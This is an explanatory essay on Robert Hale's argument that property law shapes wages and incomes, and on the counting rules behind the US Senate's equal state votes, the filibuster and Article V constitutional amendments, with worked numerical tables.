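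Hale then considers a man who owns nothing and would rather not work for an employer. No law forbids eating in general, but all the food in the community belongs to somebody, and the law forbids him to eat any of it without the owner's permission. He cannot grow his own food or make goods to sell, because the land and machinery he would need also belong to others. He needs money to get past these prohibitions, and he can get it only by working for someone who has some. Hale concludes that the law "coerces him into wage-work under penalty of starvation".

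No single employer holds this power. The man can turn one down and try another, so each employer's power over him depends on how hard it is to find work elsewhere. He also has power of his own because he can refuse to work, which Hale describes as an actual power that the law neither creates nor destroys. If workers had no such power, an employer would still have to keep them alive, for the same reason that he feeds his horses. Generosity aside, he pays them more than that because they might leave. Hale counts the workers' threat to leave as coercion too, and calls income "the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons".

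Hale uses "coercion" much more broadly than most thinkers, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, have commonly reserved it for the kind of power that states and other forceful or violent agents have. He defends his usage with the case of a driver who offers, for a thousand dollars, to stop his car before it hits a pedestrian. Most people would call this a threat because the driver has a duty to stop, even though he is only threatening to do nothing. But if coercion means threatening to break a legal duty, every legal system forbids private coercion by definition. If it means threatening to break a moral duty, people must agree on what they owe each other before they can call anything coercive. Hale therefore uses the word without implying that a coercive act is wrong.

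### A wage bargain in numbers

Hale gave no figures for his wage bargain, so these are invented for illustration. Suppose a job produces 100 a week. The worker and the employer must both agree before it can start, so each has a veto. If either refuses, the default outcome is that each gets their fallback, which is what they would get without the other. If each has a fallback of 20, the job adds 60 to what they could get separately. They split this equally, so the wage is 20 + 30 = 50.

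The legislature might change the law to open some common land where anyone may graze animals and cut firewood, so that the worker could get 40 without the job. Or it might close land that used to be open and leave her with nothing.

| Law | Worker's fallback | Employer's fallback | What the job adds | Wage | Employer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Common land opened | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
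| Common land closed | 0 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

If the worker's fallback is *w* and the employer's is *e*, the wage is 50 + (*w* − *e*)/2. In all three cases, no law sets the wage, and the worker's skill and output are the same. The worker who earns 60 earns more because she could graze animals, even if she never does. No row shows a wage without law, because a fallback of 20 depends on who owns the land just as much as a fallback of 40 does.

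Property law is far from the only influence. If a rival employer offers her 70, that offer becomes her fallback and the wage rises to 75. Changes in the law can also affect how much there is to share. If opening the land discouraged investment and the job's output fell to 80, the worker would get 50, no more than she had at the start, and the employer would get 30.

Carver hoped to raise low wages by making unskilled labour scarcer, through better education and limits on immigration. Hale thought this might work, but he asked why Carver took so little interest in changing the legal arrangements that determine who can withhold what.

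### Property as a kind of government

Four years later, the philosopher Morris Cohen gave the argument a political form. In *Property and Sovereignty*, Cohen (1927) describes property as a relation between people. If I own a field, others need my consent to use it, and if they need the field to live, I can make them do what I want, within limits. Roman lawyers distinguished an individual's rule over things from a prince's rule over people, but Cohen argued that anyone who owns what others need also has some rule over those people.

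He added that property law protects what people already have and also determines who will get goods that do not exist yet. For example, a court that lets a gas company earn 6% a year on its investment gives the company a claim on part of what society will produce.

Cohen denied that this was an argument against private property. He thought that every society needs some form of government and that economic compulsion may be as necessary as political compulsion, but that people should judge the power of owners by the same standards as any other government. Later writers have questioned the comparison. In an article also called *Property and Sovereignty* (2017), the philosopher Arthur Ripstein grants that owners and rulers can both tell others what to do, but argues that the two kinds of authority cover different matters and that treating them as one causes confusion. Merrill, in *Property and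 Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, accepts that property and political sovereignty are alternative forms of government but rejects the idea that a society gets more of one by having less of the other, since owners who want strong rights against strangers also want plenty of help from the state.

### Does redistribution need a special justification?

Hale's descriptive claim is that incomes depend on legal rules, and the wage example makes this claim hard to deny. It does not follow that changing the present distribution needs no special justification, although people often draw that normative conclusion because the law produced the distribution.

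The philosopher Matt Zwolinski gives a counterexample in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026). A dying patient needs a kidney, and a healthy person refuses to donate one. The state protects her refusal just as it protects a landowner's, so on Hale's definition she is coercing the patient. Few people would conclude that a legislature may reassign her kidney as it might reassign a grazing right. The moral weight of her right to her own body does not come from the police who enforce it.

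Hale could accept the example, because he never said that coercion was wrong in itself. His argument defeats the narrower objection that redistribution is coercive and the market is free. Someone who wants to protect existing incomes has to give a different reason, and Hale discussed several. High pay may draw people into producing what is scarce. The rich may invest more of their money than the poor would, which could raise everyone's income later. And someone who paid the full market price for a right has some claim to sympathy if the state takes it away.

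Hale pointed out, however, that the law protects such expectations unevenly. It shields property from some losses but gives no similar protection to a job, or to a skill acquired at great cost. Cohen gave the example of Prohibition, which took property from brewers and jobs from bartenders. The law did not recognise those jobs as belonging to the bartenders, though many of them found it hard to start a new trade late in life.

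Cohen nevertheless thought the status quo in property should stand until somebody showed that a change was worth the effort, because people plan around what they have and reopening every old title would make everyone insecure. He thought reformers could often show this. He was inclined to agree with Emerson that, when slavery was abolished, compensation was due to the slaves before their owners.

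### Rights that come before the state

Believers in natural rights deny that the law produced the distribution. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people own themselves and their labour, and that a person who works unowned land makes it hers, provided she leaves enough and as good for others. In his account, people set up governments later to protect what they already owned. On this view, police who remove a trespasser from a field do not create the owner's right, just as they do not create the right to life when they arrest a murderer.

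Robert Nozick applied the idea to employment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined twenty-six men and twenty-six women who all rank the possible partners in the same order. Once the other fifty have paired off, the last man and the last woman can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick argued that nobody has forced them into this, because the others were entitled to marry whom they liked. In the same way, he argued, a worker who must take a bad job or starve still chooses voluntarily if everyone who narrowed her options acted within their rights.

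This reply does not depend on how anyone defines coercion. In *Coercion as a Political Concept* (Cato Unbound, 2007), the philosopher Liam Murphy notes that the word does not appear in the index of Nozick's book. Murphy does not share Nozick's conclusions but thinks this was the right approach, because the real dispute is about which rights people have and how much weight those rights carry.

But natural rights do not automatically support the status quo. Nozick required holdings to have a just history, which much conquered land lacks, and he allowed that correcting past injustice might temporarily require a more extensive state. Locke's principle also does not settle how long a patent should last, whether a landowner owns the oil under her field, or whether shareholders must pay a company's debts. Locke himself wrote that under governments, laws regulate the right of property. Cohen doubted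 that labour could settle who owns what even in simple cases, since the carpenter, the lumberman, the transport worker and the policeman who kept the peace while they worked all contribute to a table's value.

### Hayek on rules, Epstein on the common law

Friedrich Hayek defended the market without relying on natural rights. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he argued that one person coerces another only by controlling her circumstances so closely that she must serve his ends instead of her own. An employer who turns her away while others are hiring does not coerce her, but the owner of the only spring in a desert might, as might the manager of a mine in a town with no other work. Hale saw this as a difference of degree, because in his account an employer's power grows as other jobs become harder to find. Hayek's definition distinguishes the cases more sharply and helps identify where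 workers have the most to fear.

Hayek also argued that people can plan their lives only if the law consists of general rules, known in advance, that apply to everyone. Officials who keep adjusting the rules to produce a particular distribution make such planning impossible. This is a good argument against a board that sets wages case by case, but a much weaker one against the laws in the table, since a rule that opens land to everyone is as general as one that closes it. Hayek himself accepted a minimum income outside the market, which would raise a worker's fallback. His argument for stability also applies to any long-standing rule. If the worker's fallback has been 40 for thirty years, she may have rented a house expecting a wage of 60.

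The law professor Richard Epstein has defended common-law rights against Hale. Epstein supports laissez-faire, but in *The Assault that Failed* (1999) he ranks Hale among its most formidable opponents. He does not claim that markets work without coercion, but argues in Cato Unbound's *Justifying (Some) Coercion* (2007) that whether coercion is justified depends on its ends, and that it can be justified when it benefits everyone in the long run. He thinks that protecting property and contract passes this test because it lets people trade, but that the minimum wage does not. Epstein would also allow taxes, public infrastructure and some control of monopolies, although UPI (2002) quotes him as saying that it was "painful" to go that far.

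Defenders of the common law also argue that a threat of violence differs from a refusal to deal. A robber leaves his victim worse off than if they had never met, while an employer who declines to hire someone leaves her where she was. This is true of any single employer and explains why the law should treat the robber differently, but Hale asked how the job seeker came to be in that position in the first place.

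Epstein's own test has a similar problem, because whether a rule benefits everyone depends on what people compare it with. Suppose that without any law the worker and the employer would get 5 each. Wages of 50 and 60 would both leave them better off, so the test gives no basis for choosing between the two wages. If the comparison is instead with a wage of 50, a wage of 60 fails the test because the employer loses 10, while if it is with a wage of 60, a wage of 50 fails because the worker loses 10.

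Epstein therefore needs a separate reason to start from the common law. In *Simple Rules for a Complex World* (1995), he argues that a few simple rules cost less to run and leave interest groups less to fight over. A legislature that could freely change people's fallbacks would face constant demands to do so. This argument resembles the case for requiring a supermajority to pass spending laws, and its strength depends on how legislatures behave.

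### The myth of pretax income

In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), Liam Murphy and the philosopher Thomas Nagel apply reasoning like Hale's to taxation. Without taxes there would be no government, and without a government hardly anyone would have an income. Yet people usually ask how much of someone's income the state may take, as if all of it were hers to begin with. According to *The Myth of Pretax Income*, a review of the book, Murphy and Nagel conclude that people can be entitled only to what a legitimate system leaves them after tax. They would judge property law and tax law together, by their results.

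Hale had made a similar point about a streetcar conductor who gives $4.95 in change to a passenger who paid with a five-dollar bill and five cents to one who paid with a dime. The difference looks unfair only if one ignores what each passenger handed over. Judging a tax only by what each person pays makes the same mistake, because it ignores what property law had already given them.

Suppose that in the wage example, instead of opening the common land, the state takes 10 from the employer and gives it to the worker, whether or not they agree on the job. The wage stays at 50, but she ends up with 60 and he with 40, the same as if the state had opened the land. Someone who uses pretax income as the baseline counts the tax as redistribution but not the land law.

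The argument from anarchy proves less than it may seem to. Few people would live long without a government either, yet they have a claim to their lives that no government gave them. A libertarian could also replace pretax income as the baseline with what people would earn under a minimal state with low taxes. Murphy and Nagel would answer that she must first show that a minimal state is just. They accept that incentives, liberty and even desert can all count in the choice of a system, so they do not claim that the state may take whatever it likes. But they give pretax income no moral weight of its own. *Misled by Property*, which discusses their book, goes further in separating taxation from property. It argues that taxation is not a form of expropriation, and that justifications of property have little bearing on whether a tax is just. If so, someone could accept Locke's account of land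 and still support a steeply progressive income tax.

### Baselines after Hale

Hale's argument rules out only one defence of a baseline, that it is what people get when the state does nothing. Cohen's presumption in favour of existing holdings rests instead on people's plans, Locke's on a moral claim about labour, and Epstein's on a prediction about legislatures. These defences can conflict. A family that has farmed stolen land for a century has a strong claim on Cohen's view but a doubtful one on Locke's.

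Hale had little faith that a majority vote could avoid the disagreement by making the baseline whatever the voters chose. He called representative government "a crude (a very crude) device" for settling conflicts by counting the people affected, and he doubted that counting them was a satisfactory basis for settling them. He also noted that a decision about a country's natural resources may matter greatly to foreigners, who have no vote on it.

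In the wage example, a district with more workers than employers might vote to open the common land, and one with more employers might vote to close it. Neither result would show which wage was fair. The result also depends on who may vote, which the law also decides. Britain and many American states once limited the vote to people with property, so property owners chose the rules that determined everyone else's fallback.

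A vote has one advantage over the other baselines, because people who come to regret the result can vote again. Vetoes weaken this advantage. If a majority sets the worker's fallback at 20 and a minority can block any later change, the wage stays at 50 even after most voters come to prefer 60.

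## Equal votes for unequal states in the US Senate

A minority's ability to keep a law that most voters want to change depends on how the voting rules count its members. The US Senate counts by state, with each state electing two of the 100 senators whatever its population. Most bills need 60 votes before the Senate can hold a final vote on them. The states' equal votes date from 1787, and Article V of the Constitution forbids taking them from a state without its consent. The Senate made the 60-vote rule itself, and a majority of senators could abolish it.

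### The bargain of 1787

Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, each state had one vote in Congress. Many delegates came to Philadelphia in May 1787 hoping to change that. George Mason of Virginia wrote to his son that the leading states mostly favoured a two-chamber national parliament with proportional representation in both chambers (letter quoted in *Maryland Committee for Fair Representation v. Tawes Appendix B*).

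The small states had little reason to give up their equal vote. Delaware had instructed its delegates to keep it, and if the convention failed, the Articles would stay in force and Delaware's vote would still count as much as Virginia's. On 16 July the convention settled on a House of Representatives with seats by population (counting each enslaved person as three-fifths of a free one) and a Senate with equal votes. Five states voted for the compromise and four against, and the Massachusetts delegates split evenly.

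Each state had one vote at the convention, and the small states used this equality to win equal votes in the Senate. The five states that voted for the compromise (Connecticut, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland and North Carolina) had about 1.2 million people at the 1790 census. The four that voted against it (Pennsylvania, Virginia, South Carolina and Georgia) had about 1.5 million. If the convention had weighted votes by population, it would probably have rejected the compromise.

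Alexander Hamilton complained that equal votes for the states shocked "every human feeling", a line that George Scialabba quotes in The American Prospect. James Madison had opposed them too, but in *Federalist* 62 he defended them as the lesser evil, since the small states would accept nothing else. It is unclear how much the large states had to concede. The new Constitution would take effect once nine of the thirteen states ratified it, so no single small state could stop it. But a state that refused would stay outside the union, and several might have refused. Delaware was the first state to ratify, once it had its two senators.

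### How few people can block a bill

In the 1790 census, Virginia had 12.7 times as many people as Delaware, or 9.1 times as many counting only free people. *Senate Democracy* (2018), a law article, puts the ratio at the founding at eleven to one. In July 2025, California had an estimated 39.4 million people and Wyoming 589,000, a ratio of 66.8 to one. These estimates come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026), and AGC, a construction trade association, reproduces the full table of states.

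To find the smallest population that could control a Senate vote, one can add up the states' populations in ascending order, starting with Wyoming's, until those states have enough senators.

| Senators | What they can do | Smallest states that elect them | People | Share of the 50 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Sustain a filibuster | 21 | 38.3 million | 11.2% |
| 51 | Win a simple majority vote | 26 | 59.6 million | 17.5% |
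| 60 | End a filibuster | 30 | 82.2 million | 24.1% |

The first two rows count the whole population of the last state, although the coalition needs only one of its senators. A candidate needs only the most votes in a state, so in principle just over half the voters in these states could elect all these senators. The 21 smallest states together have fewer people than California but have 42 senators to its two.

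In 1790, according to *Senate Democracy*, states with about 30% of the population could elect a Senate majority. That share has since fallen to 17.5%, and most of the fall seems to have happened before this century. Scialabba's figures from the early 2000s are close to today's, with half the population electing 18 senators and senators from states with 11% of it able to sustain a filibuster. The final version of *Senate Democracy* warns that by 2040 two-thirds of Americans may have only thirty senators, but this was already nearly true in 2025, when the fifteen largest states had 66.3% of the population.

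The shares in the table are minimums, and real coalitions represent far more people because small states disagree with each other. The 21 smallest states include Vermont and Hawaii as well as Wyoming and Utah. In the Senate that meets in January 2027, these states will have 20 Democrats and 22 Republicans, counting independents with the party they sit with. If each senator is counted as representing half of their state's population, all 44 Republican senators together will represent 36.1% of the population, and any 41 of them will represent at least 24.6%, more than twice the minimum.

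### Dahl's question

The political scientist Robert Dahl made the best-known modern case against equal votes for states in *How Democratic Is the American Constitution?* (2001). His standard is political equality, which Gamwell (2002), in a review with the same title, explains as the equal right of all adult citizens to take part, directly or through representatives, in decisions they will have to obey. California and Wyoming each elect two senators, but California has 67 times as many people.

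In *Chapter 3.0. Democracy and the Constitution, Introduction*, which reprints part of the book, Dahl calls the framers wise but limited by ignorance, since they had no experience of a large representative democracy. Later generations do, and Dahl compared the United States with the other countries that have been democracies continuously since 1950, 22 in all. The New Yorker reports that only six of these are federations and only four have a strong second chamber. None copied the American combination of an independent president, winner-takes-all elections, extensive judicial review and a powerful, very unequal upper house.

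This comparison shows that a lasting democracy can do without a Senate like the American one. It is weaker evidence that the Senate does harm, and Dahl admitted that it is hard to trace a country's economic and social record to its constitution. Australia also gives its states equal representation, with twelve senators each, although New South Wales has about fifteen times as many people as Tasmania.

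Dahl also asked why these minorities should get extra protection when others do not. The Bill of Rights and the courts already protect everyone, so a defender of equal votes must say what further interest people in small states have that a national majority might harm. For example, a dairy farmer in Vermont and one in California may want the same farm policy, but the Vermonter has 61 times the weight in the Senate. Tenants, followers of unpopular religions and the very poor may lose national votes just as often, but they get no extra weight unless they live in a small state.

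Dahl accepted some vetoes. He thought the Supreme Court should be able to strike down federal laws that violate fundamental democratic rights, a veto that depends on what a law does to people rather than where they live. *Democracy's False Prophet*, an otherwise hostile review from the Mises Institute, praises the passage in which he argues this.

### Three defences of equal votes

Federalists answer that Dahl counts the wrong thing, because the Senate represents states, which run schools, police forces and most criminal courts, and an association of governments normally gives each member an equal voice. Madison called the equal vote a recognition of the sovereignty that the states kept. This argument is strongest for the original thirteen, which existed before the union and could have refused to join. Congress admitted the other 37 and drew many of their borders. In 1889 it admitted Dakota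 Territory as two states instead of one, and North and South Dakota now have four senators for 1.7 million people. But a state government provides public services however its borders came about, and people may have planned their lives around its powers, which was Cohen's reason for presuming in favour of existing property.

Another defence is that equal votes prevent a few large states from governing the rest. The nine largest states have a majority of the population, and in a purely proportional Congress they could outvote the other 41. Because a bill must also pass the House, equal votes let small states block laws but not impose them. But the President and the Senate appoint federal judges without the House, so in theory senators from states with 17.5% of the population could confirm a judge for life.

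This protection probably does not need equal votes. *The Senate* (1997) proposes allocating seats by population and adding a supermajority rule. With a 60% threshold, senators representing just over 40% of the people could block a bill, whether those people lived in six states or thirty. The article concedes that this proposal has almost no chance of being adopted under the present Constitution.

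The remaining defence of equal representation is stability, but this stability comes from long, staggered terms. Senators serve six years and voters elect only about a third of them at a time, so one election rarely changes the whole chamber. This would be equally true if California had more senators. People who value the Senate as a brake on change now usually have the filibuster in mind.

### The 60-vote rule

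The Constitution does not mention the filibuster. In 1806 the Senate dropped a motion that could have let a majority end debate, and until 1917 it had no formal way to stop a senator from talking. The rule it adopted that year let two-thirds of those voting end debate, a procedure called *cloture*. In 1975 the Senate changed the requirement to three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. The old threshold depended on how many senators voted. It was 67 if all 100 did, which is why critics often describe the change as a drop from 67 votes to 60, but only 54 if 80 did. Under the current rule, a senator's absence has the same effect as a vote against cloture.

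Cloture motions rose from 44 in 1973–74 to 266 in 2023–24, according to The New Republic's *Why I'm Nervous as Hell*. The rise overstates the growth in obstruction, because many recent motions concern nominations, which a simple majority can now confirm. Southern senators used the filibuster for decades against civil rights and anti-lynching bills.

The 60-vote rule was still in force on 1 December 2026, according to *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene 2026). President Trump had pressed the Republican majority leader, John Thune, to abolish it, and Thune refused. The incoming Democratic majority is divided. *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster* (Cole) reports that one of its members, John Fetterman, campaigned against the filibuster in 2022 but now supports it. A simple majority could end the rule by reinterpreting it, as majorities did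 for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court Justices in 2017. The Democrats would need 51 votes, because a Republican vice president would break ties, so with 56 seats they could lose five of their own and still succeed.

Ending the 60-vote rule would change less in 2027 than either side suggests. President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and the Democrats will be well short of the votes to override him. A Republican filibuster adds no real obstacle to a bill he would veto, just as Tsebelis's French president adds none when he agrees with the parliamentary majority. The rule matters for bills that Trump would sign but 41 senators oppose, and it will matter more if one party later wins the presidency and both chambers.

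The rule also has a large exception, since some budget bills need only a simple majority. The New Republic argues that Democrats will need Republican votes to reverse cuts to Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes), restore health insurance subsidies and raise the minimum wage. The first two involve federal spending, so a budget bill might carry them. The minimum wage probably needs 60 votes, because the Senate's parliamentarian advised in 2021 that it did not belong in such a bill. The exception therefore favours people who want to change taxes or benefits over people who want to regulate private conduct. Law & Liberty's case for supermajority rules, which is firmest on spending, would suggest nearly the opposite. (Ordinary annual spending bills do still need 60 votes.)

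Defenders of the filibuster say that it makes the parties compromise. According to RealClearPolitics' *The Senate Filibuster Hangs By a Thread* (2026), the columnist Rich Lowry adds that it stops temporary majorities from making momentous changes. This argument has some force, since a Republican majority of six is about to become a Democratic majority of twelve. But the filibuster also protects what earlier temporary majorities enacted.

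The framers required supermajorities only for particular decisions, such as treaties and removing officials after impeachment, and Hamilton argued against supermajority requirements in *Federalist* 22. Mike Pence, Trump's former vice president, is therefore wrong to attribute the 60-vote threshold to the founders' design. The New Republic also claims that the parties would cooperate more without the filibuster, because a senator who cannot stop a bill may trade her vote for an amendment. That is plausible when the majority needs a few extra votes or wants political cover, but a majority with votes to spare has less reason to trade.

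### Federal money for small states

Frances Lee, in *Senate Representation and Coalition Building in Distributive Politics* (2000), explains why small states might do well out of federal spending even without a common programme. Every senator has one vote, but those from small states are much cheaper to win over. At 2025 populations, a leader who offered $500 per resident for a senator's support would spend $294 million in Wyoming and nearly $20 billion in California.

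Jeffrey Clemens and Stan Veuger measured small states' advantage in *Politics and the Distribution of Federal Funds* (2021), using four packages of pandemic aid to state and local governments. Each additional senator or representative per million residents was associated with about $670 more in aid per resident. Wyoming had 5.2 members of Congress per million people in 2020 and California had 1.4, so the estimate implies a difference of about $2,500 per person. Part of the reason is that one fund in the CARES Act of March 2020 guaranteed every state at least $1.25 billion, or roughly $2,170 for each person in Wyoming.

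A comparison across fifty states can't show that the Senate caused the whole difference. Some costs of running a state do not shrink with its population, so a minimum grant may be reasonable. In *Why Do Small States Receive More Federal Money?* (2013), Valentino Larcinese, Leonzio Rizzo and Cecilia Testa studied federal spending from 1978 to 2002 and found that fast-growing states received less per person, whether they were large or small. This accounted for most of the apparent small-state advantage. Budgets that lag behind population growth would produce that pattern even if Senate seats were allocated by population.

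State legislatures provide better evidence that the distribution of seats affects the distribution of money, because courts forced them to change how they allocated seats. Many states once gave thinly populated counties far more than their share of seats. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the Supreme Court required states to apportion seats by population in both chambers of their legislatures. *The Senate* points out that the Court rejected history and the interests of particular groups as reasons to depart from this rule, although people use both to defend the US Senate.

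In *Equal Votes, Equal Money* (2002), Stephen Ansolabehere, Alan Gerber and James Snyder studied the effects of court-ordered redistricting of state legislatures. Counties with more seats per person had received more state money per person, and those that lost seats then lost part of their share. The paper estimates the total shift at about $7 billion a year. Comparing counties before and after redistricting makes it much harder to attribute the difference in funding to some fixed feature of rural counties. The estimate does not show how large the effect is in Washington, where the President and a House apportioned by population also shape the budget.

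The effect on other policy is harder to measure, because nobody can observe which bills a proportional Senate would have written or passed. Recounting old votes by population shows only how the same votes would have added up, and senators might have voted differently under different rules.

### Which party gains

The elections of November 2026 gave the Democrats 56 Senate seats and the Republicans 44, although critics of the Senate often also say that it favours Republicans, who do better in small and thinly populated states. CBS News reported the result in *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026) when the last race ended.

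The table below draws on *Senate Popular Vote and Proportion of Population Represented by Party 1990-2026*, an anonymous spreadsheet. Its population figure for 2026 matches the Census estimates. It adds votes over three elections because electing the whole Senate takes three. The last column leaves out votes for minor candidates.

| Senate after the election of | Democratic seats | Population those senators represent | Democratic share of the two-party vote |
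|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 45 | 50.5% | 50.6% |
| 2008 | 59 | 62.1% | 54.0% |
| 2012 | 55 | 58.2% | 53.3% |
| 2024 | 47 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| 2026 | 56 | 63.9% | 52.5% |

In 2026 the Democrats' share of seats was larger than their share of the vote but smaller than the share of the population their senators represent. The population gap, 7.9 points, is the widest of the five. The population measure exaggerates, because it counts everyone in a state as a supporter of whoever won there. It now counts half of Texas as Democratic, although 42.9% of the state's voters chose the Republican, according to Financial Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). The vote measure also misleads in a landslide, since winner-takes-all elections usually give the larger party a bonus in seats. Close elections are a better test. In 2004 and 2024 the Democrats won slightly more than half the vote but ended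 up with only 45 and 47 seats.

Kondik (2026), in *The New Shape of the Senate*, sorts the states by how they voted in Trump's three presidential elections. The 25 states he won every time have 43.6% of the population but half the seats. The 19 he never won have 41.3% of the population and 38% of the seats. The other six have 15.1% of the population and 12% of the seats. If the states in the first two groups elected only senators from the party they backed for president, Republicans would start with 50 seats and Democrats with 38.

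In 2026 many states that had voted for Trump in 2024 elected Democratic senators. These states moved roughly 20 points toward the Democrats, according to CBS News' *The 2026 blue wave, in charts* (2026). The Democrats will hold eight seats in the 25 solidly Trump states, including one in Kansas, where they had last won a Senate race in 1932. Open Canada's *A Huge Vote Against Trump* (2026) explains that the war with Iran and high fuel prices had hurt the Republicans, who were also defending 22 of the 35 seats up for election. The result shows that Democrats are not locked out of the Senate, though they may still usually need more votes than Republicans to win it.

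The smallest states are not especially Republican either. The ten smallest will have eleven Democratic senators and nine Republicans. California matters more because its two Democratic senators represent so many people. Without California, the gap between the Democrats' share of the population and their share of seats would fall from 7.9 percentage points to 4.1.

The advantage also depends on how consistently each state elects senators from the same party. In 1979–81, 27 states had one senator from each party, so a small state's extra weight often went to both parties. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Senate has fewest split delegations since direct elections began* (2026) counts only three such states in the outgoing Senate and ten in the next.

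Because each state has equal votes in the Senate, the filibuster can protect either a majority or a minority of the population. After the 2024 election, the 47 Democrats who could block a Republican bill represented 53.5% of the population. Benjamin Eidelson's *The Majoritarian Filibuster* (2013) calls such a filibuster majoritarian because the senators blocking the bill represent more people than those supporting it. From January 2027, the same rule will let senators who represent 36.1% of the population block bills that the other senators support.

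## Amending the US Constitution and the call for a new convention

Giving California more senators than Wyoming would require changing the Constitution, and the rule for changing it also counts states instead of people. The convention of 1787 added that rule, Article V, late and with little debate. It was looser than the rule in the Articles of Confederation, which required all thirteen state legislatures to consent to an amendment. Sanford Levinson points out in *Article V After 230 Years*, a 2019 law article, that the earlier rule let Rhode Island, with about a sixtieth of the population, stop a change that the other twelve states wanted. The delegates in Philadelphia ignored Rhode Island's veto and required only nine states to ratify the new Constitution.

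### Who can stop an amendment

An amendment must be proposed and then ratified, and there are two ways to do each. Congress can propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Or the legislatures of two-thirds of the states (34 of 50) can apply for a convention, which Congress must call and which can propose amendments. Three-quarters of the states (38) must then ratify the amendment, either through their legislatures or through state ratifying conventions. Congress chooses the method of ratification, and the president has no veto.

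Congress has proposed every amendment so far and has sent only one, the 1933 repeal of Prohibition, to state conventions for ratification. Supporters of repeal feared that temperance groups had too much influence over state legislators.

The table assumes full attendance in Congress. The last column adds up the populations of the smallest states, using the Census estimates for 2025.

| Stage | Votes needed | Enough to block | Smallest share of the population |
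|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal by Congress | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 34 senators | 7.4% (17 states) |
| Call for a convention | 34 states | 17 states | 7.4% |
| Ratification | 38 states | 13 states | 4.4% |

Thirteen states can block an amendment, and the thirteen smallest have about 15 million people. In 1790, when four of the thirteen states could block one, the smallest four had about 9% of the population. Every state legislature except Nebraska's has two chambers, and both must agree to ratify. Opponents can therefore stop an amendment by winning one chamber in each of 13 states, while supporters must win at least 75 of the country's 99 chambers.

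As in the Senate, actual blocking coalitions are larger than the minimum. In 1972 Congress sent the states the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have banned sex discrimination by government. According to Levinson, 35 states with about 70% of the population had ratified it when the deadline passed, three short of the 38 required. The 38 smallest states, however, have only about 40% of the population, and they could ratify an amendment that the twelve largest all opposed. The House would probably not propose such an amendment, but a convention might.

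Article V bars taking away a state's equal Senate vote without its consent, so each state can veto the loss of its own equal vote, much as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can block amendments to the UN Charter. Thirty-three states now have a larger share of the Senate than of the population, and a proportional Senate would need the consent of all of them. Some lawyers think reformers could first repeal this ban by an ordinary amendment and then reallocate the seats. Nobody has tried, and this approach would still need at least 21 of the 33 to ratify.

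In *Getting from here to there*, Baker (1999) used similar arithmetic against a proposed amendment that would have required a supermajority for spending bills. Small states benefit from federal spending under the existing rules, so the amendment's supporters would have to convince many of them that they would gain more from the new rule than they would lose in federal money.

### The record

Members of Congress have introduced nearly 12,000 proposals to amend the Constitution. Congress has sent 33 of them to the states, which have ratified 27. The first ten, ratified in 1791, form the Bill of Rights. Levinson thinks Article V worked well in those early years, since two more amendments soon followed, one to reverse a Supreme Court decision and one to repair the method of electing presidents. There were no more for sixty years, until the Civil War. Four took effect between 1913 and 1920. The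 most recent, ratified in 1992, concerns congressional pay and was proposed in 1789. No amendment proposed after 1971 has been ratified.

One of the six failed amendments became unnecessary. After the Supreme Court twice struck down federal laws against child labour, Congress proposed an amendment in 1924 to allow such laws. Only 28 of the 48 states ratified it, and 36 were needed. The Court later changed its reading of the Constitution, Congress passed a new child labour law in 1938, and the Court upheld it in 1941.

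### Levinson's iron cage

Levinson, a law professor at the University of Texas, argued in *Our Undemocratic Constitution* (2006) that judges cannot fix the Constitution's worst defects. He later distinguished two parts of the Constitution, as Pozen (2019) explains in *The Shrinking Constitution of Settlement*. The Constitution of Conversation consists of open phrases such as "due process", which lawyers argue about and judges can reinterpret, as they did in 1937. The Constitution of Settlement consists of plain rules, such as two senators for each state, which leave nothing to interpret.

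*How the United States Constitution Contributes to the Democratic Deficit in America* (Levinson, 2007) lists eight complaints, mostly about the Constitution's plain rules: the equal votes of states in the Senate, the Electoral College, the president's power to veto bills he merely dislikes, the difficulty of removing an incompetent president, the weeks that a defeated president stays in office, life tenure for Supreme Court Justices, the lack of any quick way to replace members of Congress if many are killed at once, and the near impossibility of amendment.

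The weeks after a presidential election show what Levinson means by a defect that interpretation cannot cure. A president who loses in November remains in office until 20 January because the Twentieth Amendment fixes the date. Levinson describes a way around this that he considers pure fantasy. The vice president would resign, the defeated president would nominate the winner as the new vice president, both chambers would immediately confirm the nomination, and the president would then resign too.

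Levinson calls the whole constitutional arrangement an "iron cage" and regards Article V as its worst part because it protects the other parts from change. Congress has proposed every amendment to the US Constitution, and most reforms would take power from someone in Congress. Nebraska's voters abolished their state senate in 1934 because they could put the question on the ballot themselves. Minnesota's voters can't do that, and their state senate survived Governor Jesse Ventura's proposal to abolish it.

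In *Bring On a New Constitutional Convention!*, Levinson (2023) thinks the difficulty of amending the Constitution also affects what people discuss, because practical politicians see that amendment is hopeless and stop mentioning it. He complains that even Bernie Sanders, who promised sweeping change in his presidential campaigns, never told voters that it might require a different structure of government.

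Levinson takes seriously the law professor Aziz Huq's argument that a new union needs a rigid amendment rule, because states that have just made hard bargains will not trust each other if the next majority can reopen them. He thinks the mistake was to set no time limit on the rule. Article V could have let two-thirds of the states, or even a simple majority, ratify amendments after fifty years. New York's constitution instead requires a vote every twenty years on whether to hold a convention, and thirteen other states have similar provisions. The existing constitution still stays in force by default, but legislators can't keep the question off the ballot.

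Levinson's remedy is a national convention that would examine the Constitution as a whole. In the 2006 book he hoped that a mass petition would persuade Congress to call one, and he wanted a national referendum on the result. By 2025, in *Reflections on the Possibility of a New Constitutional Convention*, he suggested choosing the delegates more or less at random, like a jury, since nobody alive has the standing that George Washington and Benjamin Franklin had in 1787. He also put the thirteen smallest states' share of the national population at 4.3%, close to the figure in the table. His 2019 figure of just under 3% was too low.

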